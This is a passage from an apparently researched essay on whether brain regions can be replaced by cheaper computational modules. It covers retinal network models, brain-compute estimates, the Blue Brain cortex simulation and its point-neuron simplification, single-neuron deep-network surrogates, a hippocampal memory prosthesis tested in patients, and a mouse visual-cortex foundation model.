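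The most surprising result comes from Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*. They trained a network of spiking neurons on natural films to predict what would appear about 100 milliseconds later, under a constraint that imitates the energy that spikes use. The network developed receptive fields like those of a retina, anticipated motion and responded to missing flashes, although nobody had designed it to do so. If modellers can guess the goal of a piece of tissue, they may be able to reproduce much of its behaviour by training a network for that goal, and use recordings mainly as a check. The goal is much easier to guess for a retina than for a patch of frontal cortex.

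### Whole-brain figures from retinal networks

Carlsmith scaled both Moravec's figure and the network figures up to the brain in several ways. All the totals are in operations per second.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Starting from Moravec's 10⁹ | Starting from the networks' 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
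| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The networks thus imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a brain. Most of that range lies above the 10¹⁷ FLOP/s that Bostrom allowed for simulating every neuron, so on these figures substitute modules would save no computation over simulating the neurons they replace.

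Carlsmith gives these totals little weight. The functional method, which scales up from a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, is one of four in his study. He puts more trust in the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second, and he allows 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. His estimates for deciding when neurons fire and for learning are similar. A third method derives an upper bound from the brain's energy use and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit. A fourth, which he discusses only briefly, starts from how much information the brain's parts can send one another. Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and he puts the chance of needing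 more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10 percent.

He has doubts about the networks partly because their makers weren't trying to save computation. He points out that an image classifier can sort colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels into 1,000 categories, ten times a second, using about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. That is less than Baccus's network uses on 50 × 50 pixels in black and white, though the classifier probably has to find edges too. There is also obvious room to reduce computation in the first layer of Baccus's network, where each filter covers 15 × 15 pixels at 40 moments and so takes 9,000 multiplications. If engineers could split such a filter into one for space and one for time, the two together would take 225 + 40, or 265.

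Still, Moravec's figure and the network figures differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, and nobody has shown how much of that gap is wasted computation. Some of it exists because the networks predict when a cell fires, which takes more computation than finding an edge. An emulation would need to make the same predictions.

### Whether cortex resembles the retina

Bostrom expected efficient programs to save at least as much computation in the cortex as in the retina. Evolution and learning have probably optimised low-level tasks such as edge extraction more than higher thought, so the cortex should contain more redundancy for a program to remove.

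Researchers disagree about how much redundancy there is even in the retina. Meister argues that its million outputs carry different information, and that cells of the same type hardly overlap in what they cover. He suspects that other brain regions look redundant partly because experimenters test them with tasks that involve only a few variables. But Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, report redundancy under more realistic conditions. Meister also said in 2019 that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons for the same variable, probably because single neurons are too noisy, and a computer wouldn't need the extra neurons.

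A bigger problem for Bostrom is that redundancy only partly explains why Moravec's programs needed so little computation. The programmers also knew exactly what the programs had to find, which nobody knows for a piece of cortex.

The retina is unusually easy to study in this respect because its inputs and outputs are clear and signals flow almost entirely in one direction. It also keeps most of its function in a dish, where an experimenter can stimulate the entire input layer by projecting a picture onto it. Genetic methods that make other neurons sensitive to light may bring some of these advantages to other tissue, and Meister names the brain's first relay for smell as a candidate. But a thousand neurons in the middle of the cortex have no natural boundary like the retina's.

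The retina is also repetitive. Ganglion cells of one type follow roughly the same rule everywhere, so a modeller who has worked out 40 rules can reuse them a million times. This works because the retina learns little. It adapts to light and to the statistics of its surroundings, but researchers who looked for anything like stored images found none, according to Open Philanthropy's notes on Meister. Experience shapes the cortex far more, so an emulation of a particular person would need the learned settings of each cortical module, even if all modules start from the same plan, as Bostrom hoped.

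Baccus answered "maybe" when asked whether modelling a cortical neuron would take about as much computation as modelling a retinal one. A cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs, and feedback between regions might make millisecond timing important, which his 10-millisecond steps would blur. He expected that modellers could handle this without simulating detailed biophysics. Meister was sympathetic to using the retina to set an upper limit on the whole brain's computation. He denied that the retina is a simple case, since it has around a hundred cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. The retina may therefore indicate fairly well how much computation a cubic millimetre of brain requires, but it is a poor guide to how easily engineers could discover the right program for the next one.

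### Accuracy, savings and connection to a brain

None of these programs required an emulated brain. Researchers built them using isolated retinas, living animals or natural films, and Moravec used only published descriptions and his experience with robots. The second step of the dependency argument is therefore false for tissue at the edge of the nervous system, because engineers can build a substitute for it without first emulating the whole brain.

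The substitutes differ in what they match. Moravec's programs perform a task that resembles the retina's. Baccus's network matches average firing in 10-millisecond steps, and he thought making it produce spikes would be easy. He also warned that a high correlation can hide a serious fault, because an error such as missing a tiger in the bushes may barely lower a model's score.

Whether the programs save any computing depends on what they are compared with. At 40 operations per millisecond, a point neuron for each of the retina's 100 million cells would take 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, plus some for the synapses. Moravec's figure of 10⁹ is thousands of times lower, but it covers only part of what the retina does. The accurate networks, at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, need more computing than the point neurons would. They would save computing only against compartment models, which Meister and Baccus both consider unnecessary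 here. A better-designed program would probably save some, since Baccus thinks one simple unit might replace every two or three of the intermediate cells. But no program has yet combined the networks' accuracy with close to a thousandfold saving.

Connecting a substitute to a living brain has proved harder than computing its output. Meister said in 2019 that after 30 years of work on artificial retinas, people with the implants were still functionally blind. He blamed the electrodes, which stimulate many nerve fibres at once, of unknown cell types. He said researchers in the field generally agreed that with a separate connection to each fibre they could compute signals that would let the brain see, but nobody could test this with the implants of that time.

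## Simulated cortex: making a detailed model cheaper

Researchers cannot control the input to a piece of cortex as they can with an isolated retina, so some build a detailed simulation of the tissue and then look for a model that behaves the same way but needs less computation. They can read every current and spike in the simulation, so they know exactly what the second model has to match. The longest attempt of this kind was the Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram and his university in Lausanne, EPFL, started with IBM in 2005.

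### The circuit that Blue Brain built

The first aim was a software copy of a neocortical column, a cylinder of rat cortex about half a millimetre wide containing 10,000 neurons. Computerwoche, a German computing weekly, reported that the team hoped to finish it in two to three years on an IBM machine capable of 22.8 trillion FLOP/s.

The full description of a circuit came ten years after the launch, and the circuit was three times larger than planned. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes about 31,000 neurons in 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex, from the area that handles touch on a young rat's hind leg. The team recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of tissue and traced the shapes of 1,009. Software then filled the volume with varied copies of these cells. Nobody had a connectome of the tissue, so the software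 placed about 37 million synapses where the branches of two cells overlapped, up to the densities found in real cortex.

Every cell in the circuit is a compartment model. A single neuron at this level of detail can require up to 20,000 differential equations, according to *Analytic Performance Modeling and Analysis of Detailed Neuron Simulations* (2019), and Blue Brain's simulations typically updated these equations 40 times per millisecond of simulated time. Markram and colleagues reproduced a range of results from brain slices and living animals without tuning the circuit to particular experiments. They also found that the neurons switch sharply from firing more or less independently to firing together in bursts when calcium rises above a critical level.

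### The upper bound that Bostrom expected

Bostrom calculated in his 2005 postscript that simulating a human brain in this much detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ ops. He wrote that if Blue Brain succeeded, it would give "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing power that human intelligence requires.

Bostrom's figure looks too low. Dividing 22.8 trillion by 10,000 gives 2.3 × 10⁹ operations per second for each neuron. Multiplying by the 10¹¹ neurons he assumed elsewhere in the paper gives 2 × 10²⁰, ten times his total, though he may have been counting only the cortex. He also assumed, as the project hoped, that the column would run in real time. Slides from the Blue Brain Project give about one neuron per processor core, running 10 to 100 times slower than real time. For a human brain on a machine of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, they project half a day of computing for each second of brain activity.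 Half a day is 43,200 seconds, so real time would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP/s, some 2,000 times his figure.

A simulation puts an upper limit on the computing needed for intelligence only if it is intelligent. A simulated patch of cortex with realistic rhythms doesn't show that a million such patches could hold a conversation. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung made a related complaint in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American. Markram had promised in 2009 to simulate a human brain within ten years, but Seung thought that Markram's project had no well-defined criterion for success, since anyone can run a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain.

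The Blue Brain Project ended in 2024 without producing a model of a human brain. Markram says in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that the Swiss government gave him 330 million francs for it. Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* reports that the project modelled 70 million neurons, about as many as a mouse brain has, and 88 billion synapses. Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* counts the mission as complete because software can now build models of mouse brain tissue semi-automatically. These models represent an average mouse rather than any one animal, and they simplify the lesser-known regions. A non-profit foundation, the Open Brain Institute, has taken over the tools.

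So Bostrom's upper bound is still an extrapolation, as it was in 2005. But the project produced a detailed circuit, which somebody could try to simplify as a test of his other idea.

### From branching cells to points

Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues (2017), in *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models*, used software to convert the whole 31,000-neuron circuit into point neurons automatically. They first chose an operating point, a state of activity like that of living cortex, and fitted the simple model to the detailed one near that state. Engineers similarly approximate a curve with a straight line near the point they care about.

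A point neuron has no branches, so every synapse has to move to the cell body. This changes its effect, because a signal from a distant branch normally arrives weakened and smeared out in time. To correct for it, the software activates a test synapse on the branch and records the voltage at the cell body. It then activates the same synapse at the cell body, and subtracts the background activity from both recordings. Dividing the first response by the second, frequency by frequency, gives a filter that makes the near synapse look like the far one. Rössert and colleagues approximated this filter with a single equation:

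τ · di_body/dt = −i_body + w · i_syn

Here i_syn is the current from the synapse and i_body is the current that the point neuron receives. The weight w sets how much of the signal gets through, and τ sets how slowly it arrives. In the farthest branches of large pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, τ reached 35 milliseconds and more than 90 percent of the signal was lost.

Once the synapses had been moved, the software replaced the cells with point neurons. It ran the circuit at three levels of background excitation and recorded each neuron's total input current and voltage for 240 seconds of simulated time. It used 180 seconds of the recording to fit a point neuron to each cell and the other 60 to check the fit. Each point neuron had 14 parameters, some of which describe how a spike makes the next one harder to trigger. About a fifth of the cells failed the checks, and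 the software gave each of these a model that had passed for another cell of the same type.

Rössert and colleagues then repeated the experiments used to validate the detailed circuit. The simplified circuit still switched from independent firing to bursts, at almost the same calcium level. When they simulated a whisker touch, most individual neurons responded much as their detailed counterparts did. Moving the synapses without the filters produced fast oscillations that the detailed circuit didn't have.

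The point version reproduced other behaviour less well. Responses in the middle of the circuit were about 25 percent weaker, and activity spread much less to the edges. The correlation between neighbouring groups of neurons faded over 176 micrometres instead of 284. The detailed circuit fell nearly silent between bursts, but the point version kept firing. The point version was also too active when the cells received less background excitation than at the operating point. Rössert and colleagues could not tell whether the lost correlations came from their method or from point neurons in general.

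For an emulation, the poor spread of activity is probably the most serious of these faults. A patch of cortex that responds well but passes on too little activity could silence the regions that depend on it, and the average firing rate in the middle of the patch wouldn't reveal the problem.

### How much computing the points save

Rössert and colleagues report no measured speed-up. They ran both circuits in NEURON, a simulator usually used for detailed cells, and left faster point-neuron simulators for later. They showed in single cells that the software could merge thousands of synaptic processes into at most 36, with a moderate increase in error. They also cite earlier work by Marasco and colleagues, who made detailed neurons run up to 200 times faster by merging dendritic branches, while keeping some of the cells' spatial structure.

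Spikes still have to travel between cells after the branches are removed. Cremonesi and Schürmann (2019), in *Telling neuronal apples from oranges*, analysed the detailed circuit, the point version and a third, simpler network. They found that how a model represents its synapses affects the load on a computer's memory more than whether its neurons have branches. They expect memory and communication to become severe bottlenecks for very large networks of any of the three kinds.

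Still, the reduction in computing can be very large. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, simulated about 80,000 simple point neurons with 300 million synapses, roughly what lies beneath a square millimetre of cortex. One machine with 128 cores took about 0.7 seconds to simulate a second. Each core therefore handled some 600 neurons faster than real time, whereas Blue Brain's slides had one neuron per core running 10 to 100 times slower than real time. The difference is a factor of roughly 10,000 to 100,000. Better processors explain perhaps a factor of ten or twenty, which leaves something like a thousandfold reduction from using simpler neurons. Kurth's network has random connections between cell types and is not a conversion of Blue Brain's circuit, so this compares only computing requirements. Since then, *neuroAIx-Framework*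 has described hardware that runs the same network 20 times faster than real time, and *BrainFuse* (2026) reproduced the network on a single consumer graphics card.

### The Allen Institute's two versions

The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, built two versions of a 230,000-neuron model of the mouse primary visual cortex. In the detailed version, about 51,000 cells have branches and membrane channels, and the rest are point neurons (Billeh, Gratiy and colleagues, 2018, in the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*). The other version consists entirely of point neurons. Both can use the same wiring files, according to *Brain Modeling ToolKit* (Dai, Gratiy and colleagues, 2020). The point version ignores the information about where on a branch each synapse sits.

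Billeh, Cai and colleagues (2019), in the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, fitted both the model's point neurons and its detailed neurons to the same recordings from real cells. Rössert and colleagues had instead derived their point neurons from a detailed simulation. Fitting both to recordings meant that errors in the detailed neurons didn't carry over to the point neurons. The two versions of the model gave consistent results, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience might offer AI safety.

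*Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* reports that a 45,000-neuron model of a single layer of the same area still did satisfactorily on many measurements after "extreme simplification", though its quantitative agreement with experiments suffered. The rules for which neurons connect to which were critical to that agreement, so modellers can apparently simplify the neurons more than the wiring.

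### A deep network for one neuron

Results from single cells seem to support the opposite conclusion. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed model of one pyramidal cell from its synaptic inputs. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the model accurately. Liu, Mavor-Parker and Barry (2022), in *Functional Connectome*, report that the best network had seven hidden layers of 128 units each.

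Much of this complexity comes from NMDA receptors, a type of channel at excitatory synapses. They pass more current when the membrane around them is already excited, so several inputs that arrive together on the same stretch of a branch can have a much larger effect than the same inputs scattered over the cell. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed these receptors from the detailed model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough to approximate it.

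The size of the larger network sets a minimum for the computation it needs. Six sets of 128 × 128 weights connect its seven layers, so one pass takes about 98,000 multiplications and as many additions. The network predicts spikes to the millisecond, so it runs one pass per millisecond, or at least 2 × 10⁸ operations per second. The real figure is higher because the network also has to read in the synaptic inputs and look back over earlier moments.

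The network can still take less computation than the detailed simulation, which may have to update 20,000 equations 40 times per millisecond. The network takes one step per millisecond and never calculates the voltage in each branch, but it does far more arithmetic than a point neuron.

| How to model one neuron | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Its share of a cheap 1,000-neuron module, from Moravec | 10³ |
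| Point neuron, without synapses | 4 × 10⁴ |
| Bostrom's allowance for simulating every neuron | 10⁶ |
| Seven-layer network | at least 2 × 10⁸ |
| Blue Brain's plan of 2005 | 2 × 10⁹ |

If simulating one cortical neuron really takes a seven-layer network, 10¹¹ neurons need at least 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and Bostrom's 10¹⁷ was too low. Rössert's conversion suggests that they need less. It cannot reproduce what happens within the branches, as its makers acknowledge, but the circuit kept most of its behaviour. Perhaps a working circuit makes little use of these effects, or perhaps rhythms and average responses are too coarse a test to show what was lost. Deciding between these explanations would take a circuit that performs a task that depends on exact spike times, and neither version of Blue Brain's circuit was built to perform such a task.

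Faster surrogates for single cells have appeared since. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) keeps the equations for the cell body and trains a small network to supply the currents that the branches would have produced. This hybrid runs up to ten times faster than the compartment model. NOBLE, a network by Ghafourpour and colleagues, is several orders of magnitude faster than solving the equations, according to *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026). But it predicts how a cell responds to a current injected at one place, which is easier than predicting its response to thousands of synapses spread across its branches.

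### One program for a thousand neurons

Every reduction in computation so far comes from simplifying the neurons. The models still contain one unit for each cell, unlike Bostrom's modules. In the table, the work on simulated cortex moves from the bottom row to the second. Moravec's figure is another fortyfold lower, before counting synapses. Bostrom's 10¹⁷ already includes most of the thousandfold gain from point neurons, so that gain is not the thousandfold gain he had in mind.

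Nobody seems to have shown the second saving in a realistic model of cortex. The closest experiment is by Liu and colleagues, who built artificial circuits with four layers of 256 units, almost exactly Bostrom's module size, and trained other networks to reproduce their outputs. For the most complex circuit, which had feedback and inhibition between neighbours, the best of these networks had eight layers of 256 units, twice the size of the circuit. Its error was still 0.22, compared with 0.76 for always guessing the average.

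They also copied a small model of the hippocampus in which ten cells each add up 15 weighted inputs and apply a threshold. The original model takes 150 multiplications, while the best surrogate, which has six layers of 256 units, takes about 356,000.

These results don't count heavily against Bostrom. Liu and colleagues chose their surrogates for accuracy, not for small size, and circuits with random weights probably contain little redundancy to remove. But the results do show that training a network on a circuit's inputs and outputs doesn't by itself reduce the computation needed. Somebody has to find a simpler description of what the circuit does, or train the network in a way that favors one.

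Population models are a more promising way to build modules that need little compute. They replace a whole group of similar neurons with equations for the group's overall activity, so the compute required barely depends on the group's size. Dai and colleagues include them in their software as a third level below detailed and point neurons, and Rössert and colleagues suggest using their point-neuron circuit as the reference for this further simplification. However, the equations don't represent which neuron fired, and Deschle and colleagues found that they can fail outside certain regimes. Networks trained on whole populations might do better, but *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology*, an October 2026 paper on single-cell surrogates, still lists interacting populations as future work. Beniaguev's thesis also only outlines experiments with circuits of surrogate neurons.

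A module that uses little compute would be hard to fit into a simulation of ordinary neurons because it would receive so many signals from outside. Kurth and colleagues give a cortical neuron 10,000 synapses and a one in ten chance of being connected to any nearby neuron. In a group of 1,000, each neuron therefore receives input from about 100 others in the group. The other 99 percent of its synapses, or nearly ten million for the whole group, carry signals from outside. At Carlsmith's rates of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, those synapses deliver between one and ten million spikes each second. Moravec's module has a budget of one million operations per second, so just counting the incoming spikes would use all of it.

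The modules would have to send each other summaries instead of spikes. This could work if all of a module's neighbours were modules too, but a single module surrounded by simulated neurons would have to translate all the spikes it received into summaries. Engineers could test a single module's accuracy in that setting, but they wouldn't see the full saving until they had replaced a large region. That gives Bostrom's dependency argument some support, although a large region is still much less than a whole brain.

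### Whether cortex comes in modules

A natural boundary around each module would help, because fewer signals would cross it. The cortex has two well-known candidates, but neither is the right size. Minicolumns have only about 100 neurons. Columns are larger groups of neurons that respond to similar things, such as touch on the same patch of skin, and estimates of their size vary widely. Blue Brain planned for 10,000 neurons and then built a circuit of 31,000.

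Kurth and colleagues call their network of 80,000 neurons a "universal building block", on the grounds that the cortex has much the same basic architecture across areas and from mouse to human. They based its size on wiring statistics: if a neuron has 10,000 synapses and connects to one neighbour in ten, it takes about 100,000 neurons to account for all its synapses. This is a sensible reason to simulate at least that many neurons, but it doesn't mean that real cortex has a boundary at that size.

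Some neuroscientists doubt that columns do anything. In a 2005 review called *The Cortical Column: A Structure Without a Function*, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams looked at the columns in visual cortex whose cells prefer one eye or the other. Only some species have these columns, and they vary a good deal within a species. Nobody had found a visual ability that depends on them.

Bostrom's argument doesn't require columns to have a function, since an engineer can pick any 1,000 neighboring neurons and try to replace them. But if every possible boundary cuts through dense connections, each module needs a complicated interface, and there may be no compact description of what it does.

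### What a copy inherits from the simulation

To make their simplified circuits, Rössert and colleagues needed only a simulated patch of cortex, which others had built from data on slices of rat cortex. They also went further than most work on the retina by letting 31,000 substitutes drive one another, so that an error in one cell could spread to the rest. Artificial input replaced the signals that would have come from the rest of the brain.

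A simplified model fitted to a simulation cannot be more faithful to the brain than the simulation is, except by luck. Before the 2015 circuit appeared, Seung objected that Blue Brain was guessing its connections from where branches happened to meet, and that experimenters had already found violations of this rule. The point version uses the same connections, so it has the same mistakes. Rössert and colleagues also list features the detailed circuit still lacked in 2017, including direct electrical contacts between cells, glial cells and lasting changes in synapses. Without lasting changes in synapses, neither version can learn.

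The Allen Institute's approach avoids part of this problem, because modellers can check each point neuron against a real cell. To check a substitute for a group of neurons in the same way, they would need recordings of that group's inputs and outputs in a living animal.

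## Modules fitted to recordings: a memory prosthesis and the mouse visual cortex

Recordings from a living animal include the signals that the rest of the brain sends to a group of neurons while the animal looks, moves and remembers. A slice of tissue lacks these signals. Two research teams have used such recordings to fit programs to pieces of brain. One built a device that reads the firing of one part of the hippocampus and stimulates another part. The other trained a network to predict the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice.

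### Predicting one part of the hippocampus from another

The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, helps form new memories. Signals pass through it in stages, and neurons in its CA3 region send their output to neurons in its CA1 region. Theodore Berger and Dong Song at the University of Southern California, with Robert Hampson and Sam Deadwyler at Wake Forest, have worked for decades on a device that could take over this link.

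*Hippocampal Prosthesis*, a description of the project, says the aim is to bypass damaged tissue by recreating the spike patterns of a healthy hippocampus. Electrodes record the spikes of CA3 neurons, and a model uses them to calculate when the CA1 neurons should fire. The device then stimulates CA1 through electrodes, sending small pulses of current in the predicted pattern. The model is nonlinear, so two CA3 spikes close together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.

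To fit the model, the team records both regions during a memory task. The model uses no information about what the person or animal is trying to remember. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected the hippocampus to be a hard place to start, but the team avoided much of the difficulty by choosing a link with electrodes on both sides and inferring the rule between them from the recordings.

The first tests were in animals. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* reports that rats that had never faced a task's long, variable delays remembered better when researchers gave them stimulation patterns taken from trained rats. If patterns carry over between brains, engineers might not have to fit every module from scratch. But a rat in such a task has very little to remember, so its patterns probably carry over more easily than the patterns for a person's memory of a particular street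 would.

### Tests in patients

Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested the method in people. Their eight subjects had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) describes two tests. In one, patients saw a simple image, waited, and then picked it out of four or five. Stimulation improved their performance by 37 percent. In the other, they had to recognise photographs up to 75 minutes after seeing them, and stimulation improved their performance by 35 percent. These percentages are relative, so a patient who normally got 50 out of 100 right would get about 68 with stimulation.

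Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory*, studied 25 patients from the same pool. The patients saw a third of the pictures with a stimulation pattern from the model, a third with a control pattern and a third with no stimulation. Stimulation began when the picture appeared and lasted four seconds. At least 15 minutes after the session, the patients tried to recognise the pictures without stimulation.

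Some patients received patterns from the original model, which predicts CA1 firing from CA3 firing, with a random pattern as the control. Others received patterns from a second model, which computes in advance one fixed pattern for each category of picture, such as animals or tools. The control for this model was the pattern for a wrong category.

| Model and patients' memory | Patients | Correct without stimulation | With the model's pattern | With the control pattern |
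|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, impaired | 5 | 55% | 73% | 40% |
| Original model, normal | 6 | 77% | 88% | 73% |
| Fixed patterns, impaired | 9 | 65% | 78% | 64% |
| Fixed patterns, normal | 10 | 71% | 81% | 74% |

The random pulses are the most informative part of this table because they lowered the score from 55 to 40 percent among patients with impaired memory. If any current in CA1 helped memory, they should have raised it. The model therefore seems to have captured something about timing and place that the brain uses. The groups are very small, though, and Roeder and colleagues sorted the patients into them after the tests. Three patients with a past head injury but normal memory gained nothing from the original model.

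A later study of the fixed patterns was less encouraging. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested five categories of picture in 14 patients, which gave 67 usable combinations of patient and category. Memory improved significantly in nine combinations and got worse in five. With patterns for the wrong category, it improved in seven and got worse in nine. About three of 67 comparisons would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. Nearly all the improvements came from patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

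A fixed pattern is also less like one of Bostrom's modules, because it doesn't depend on CA3's activity at the time. The original model produced somewhat larger gains in 2022, as one would expect if that activity matters, but the two groups of patients were too small and too different to show whether it does.

In their August 2026 review, *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, Mo, Zhao and colleagues still describe the human results as a proof of concept that has not yet been shown to generalize. They count only eight patients for the original method, although the 2022 study lists 13. Michael Kahana's group at the University of Pennsylvania may reach the clinic first. Penn Today's *A ‘breakthrough’ to restore memory* (2026) reports that the group is closer than ever to an AI-guided device for memory loss.

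### Help for tissue that still works

The device assisted the patients' hippocampus rather than replacing it. Their scores on unstimulated pictures show that they could form memories without the device. In the 2024 study, the equipment could stimulate at most 16 channels, in a region with millions of neurons. Hampson described the effect as a boost to a patient's own memory.

Replacing the tissue would be harder, as Roeder and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper, because the team fits its model to recordings of successful memory, and a patient with severe damage may no longer produce any. A replacement would still need to supply the right patterns, perhaps from other people's brains, as in the rat experiment.

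Still, the project gives the dependency argument its first case of a program that changed what a living brain could do. Building it did not require an emulated brain. The program matches the spikes of a few recorded neurons, and the memory test shows whether the match is good enough to be useful. It ran fast enough to stimulate patients during a task, but it covers so few cells that its speed reveals little about the computing power needed to replace a thousand. It also worked when connected, which the artificial retinas of 2019 largely failed to do. But each burst lasted only four seconds. A permanent substitute would keep influencing the rest of the brain, which would change the signals reaching CA3, and errors would have much more time to build up.

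### A network trained on the mouse visual cortex

The second project covers far more neurons but sends nothing back to the brain. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. The mice were awake, with their heads fixed in front of a screen, and could run on a treadmill while a microscope filmed their neurons through a window in the skull.

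The network has four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's eye to work out which part of the film falls where on the retina. Another takes in running speed and pupil size, which indicate how alert the animal is. Both send their results to a large shared core, which computes 512 features for each place in the visual field and keeps some memory of earlier frames. Finally, a readout turns these features into a prediction for each neuron:

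r = exp(h · w + b)

Here h is the list of 512 features at the neuron's preferred place in the visual field, and w is the neuron's own list of 512 weights. The constant b sets the neuron's baseline, and r is its predicted response.

The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, then froze it. For each new mouse, they fitted only the other three parts. This works if the visual cortex of every mouse computes roughly the same features and individual neurons differ mainly in how they combine those features.

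To measure accuracy, Wang and colleagues played the same films several times and averaged each neuron's responses. They correlated this average with the prediction and corrected for noise, much as Baccus did for the retina, so a perfect model would score 1. In four new mice, networks with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of film to reach a median score of 0.65, while networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour.

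The shared core also helped with stimuli that weren't in the training data, including still photographs, flashing dots, moving dots, noise and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, the new networks scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes of ordinary film, while networks without the shared core again needed more than an hour. The predictions were also accurate for individual neurons. In three mice with about 30,000 neurons between them, the team compared the angle each cell responded to most strongly in the animal and in the network. For the 11 percent of cells that were most selective, the typical difference was four degrees.

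This is good evidence against the worry that a program fitted to recordings will fail on new inputs. But all of these inputs were pictures on a screen in front of a mouse that couldn't turn its head. And squaring the score of 0.65 gives about 0.42, so for a typical neuron the network accounts for only about two fifths of the variation that a perfect model could predict.

The scoring method also hides part of the problem, because averaging over repeated showings removes most of whatever changes from one showing to the next, including influences from elsewhere in the brain. Accuracy fell by only 2.8 percent when Wang and colleagues removed the part of the network that handles running speed and pupil size, but because of this averaging, the small drop doesn't show that the animal's state barely affects these neurons. An emulation has to reproduce the changes between showings, because the next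 group of neurons has to respond to what this group does now.

### What activity reveals about structure

Wang and colleagues also applied the network to data from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a project that studied the visual cortex of one mouse. Over 14 sessions, researchers recorded more than 70,000 excitatory neurons while the mouse watched films. They then mapped the wiring of the same cubic millimetre of cortex with electron microscopes, reconstructing about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses.

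Each session supplied only 33 to 53 minutes of usable recording. Networks trained on single sessions reached median scores between 0.48 and 0.65, and with the shared core the medians rose to between 0.58 and 0.76. Mapping had destroyed the tissue, but researchers could still test a model of it with new stimuli.

Each neuron has its own 512 weights, so the team could test whether these predict the cell's anatomy. A simple classifier used them to identify which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It also sorted neurons into 11 types, defined by their shape, with 32 percent accuracy, compared with 9 percent for guessing. The weights improved the predictions even when the classifier was also given each cell's depth. This matters because the types lie in different layers and deeper cells give noisier recordings, so some of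 the accuracy could have come from depth.

Another MICrONS study used the weights to predict which neurons connect to each other, and did better than physical closeness alone would allow. Recordings of what neurons do could therefore help to correct models like Blue Brain's, which placed synapses wherever branches came close together. Recordings can't yet replace a connectome, since a classifier that is right a third of the time would give most neurons the wrong type.

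### The cost per neuron

Wang and colleagues don't report how many operations the core takes, so the total per neuron can't be calculated, but the readout can be estimated. For each frame, a neuron's weighted sum takes 512 multiplications and about as many additions. Interpolating the features at the neuron's exact position from the four nearest grid points takes some 3,600 more operations. At 30 frames per second, the readout takes about 140,000 operations per second for each neuron.

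That is more than the 40,000 for a point neuron without synapses, but less than the million Bostrom allowed for simulating each neuron. The readouts alone for a module of 1,000 neurons would take 140 times the million operations per second that Moravec allowed.

The computation the core adds per neuron depends on how many neurons share it. If the core took 10¹⁰ operations per second, for example, and served 10,000 neurons, it would add a million operations per second for each neuron, and the network would need no less computation than Bostrom's figure. With a million neurons, it would add only 10,000. Large learned modules could therefore need far fewer operations per neuron than small ones, provided the neurons share most of their features.

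A smaller core might also be enough. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes two-layer models that predict how neurons in mouse and monkey visual cortex respond to still images. The models are based in part on recordings of 29,608 neurons in six mice. The film network also has to handle motion, so it may not be possible to simplify it as much.

However, the comparison with simulated neurons makes the network look more efficient than it is. In most sessions, the microscope measured each cell only about six times per second, and the team filled in the values between measurements to match the film's 30 frames per second. A spiking simulation takes a step every millisecond or less. Running the same readout a thousand times per second would take more than four million operations per second for each neuron.

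### Why the visual network can't take the tissue's place

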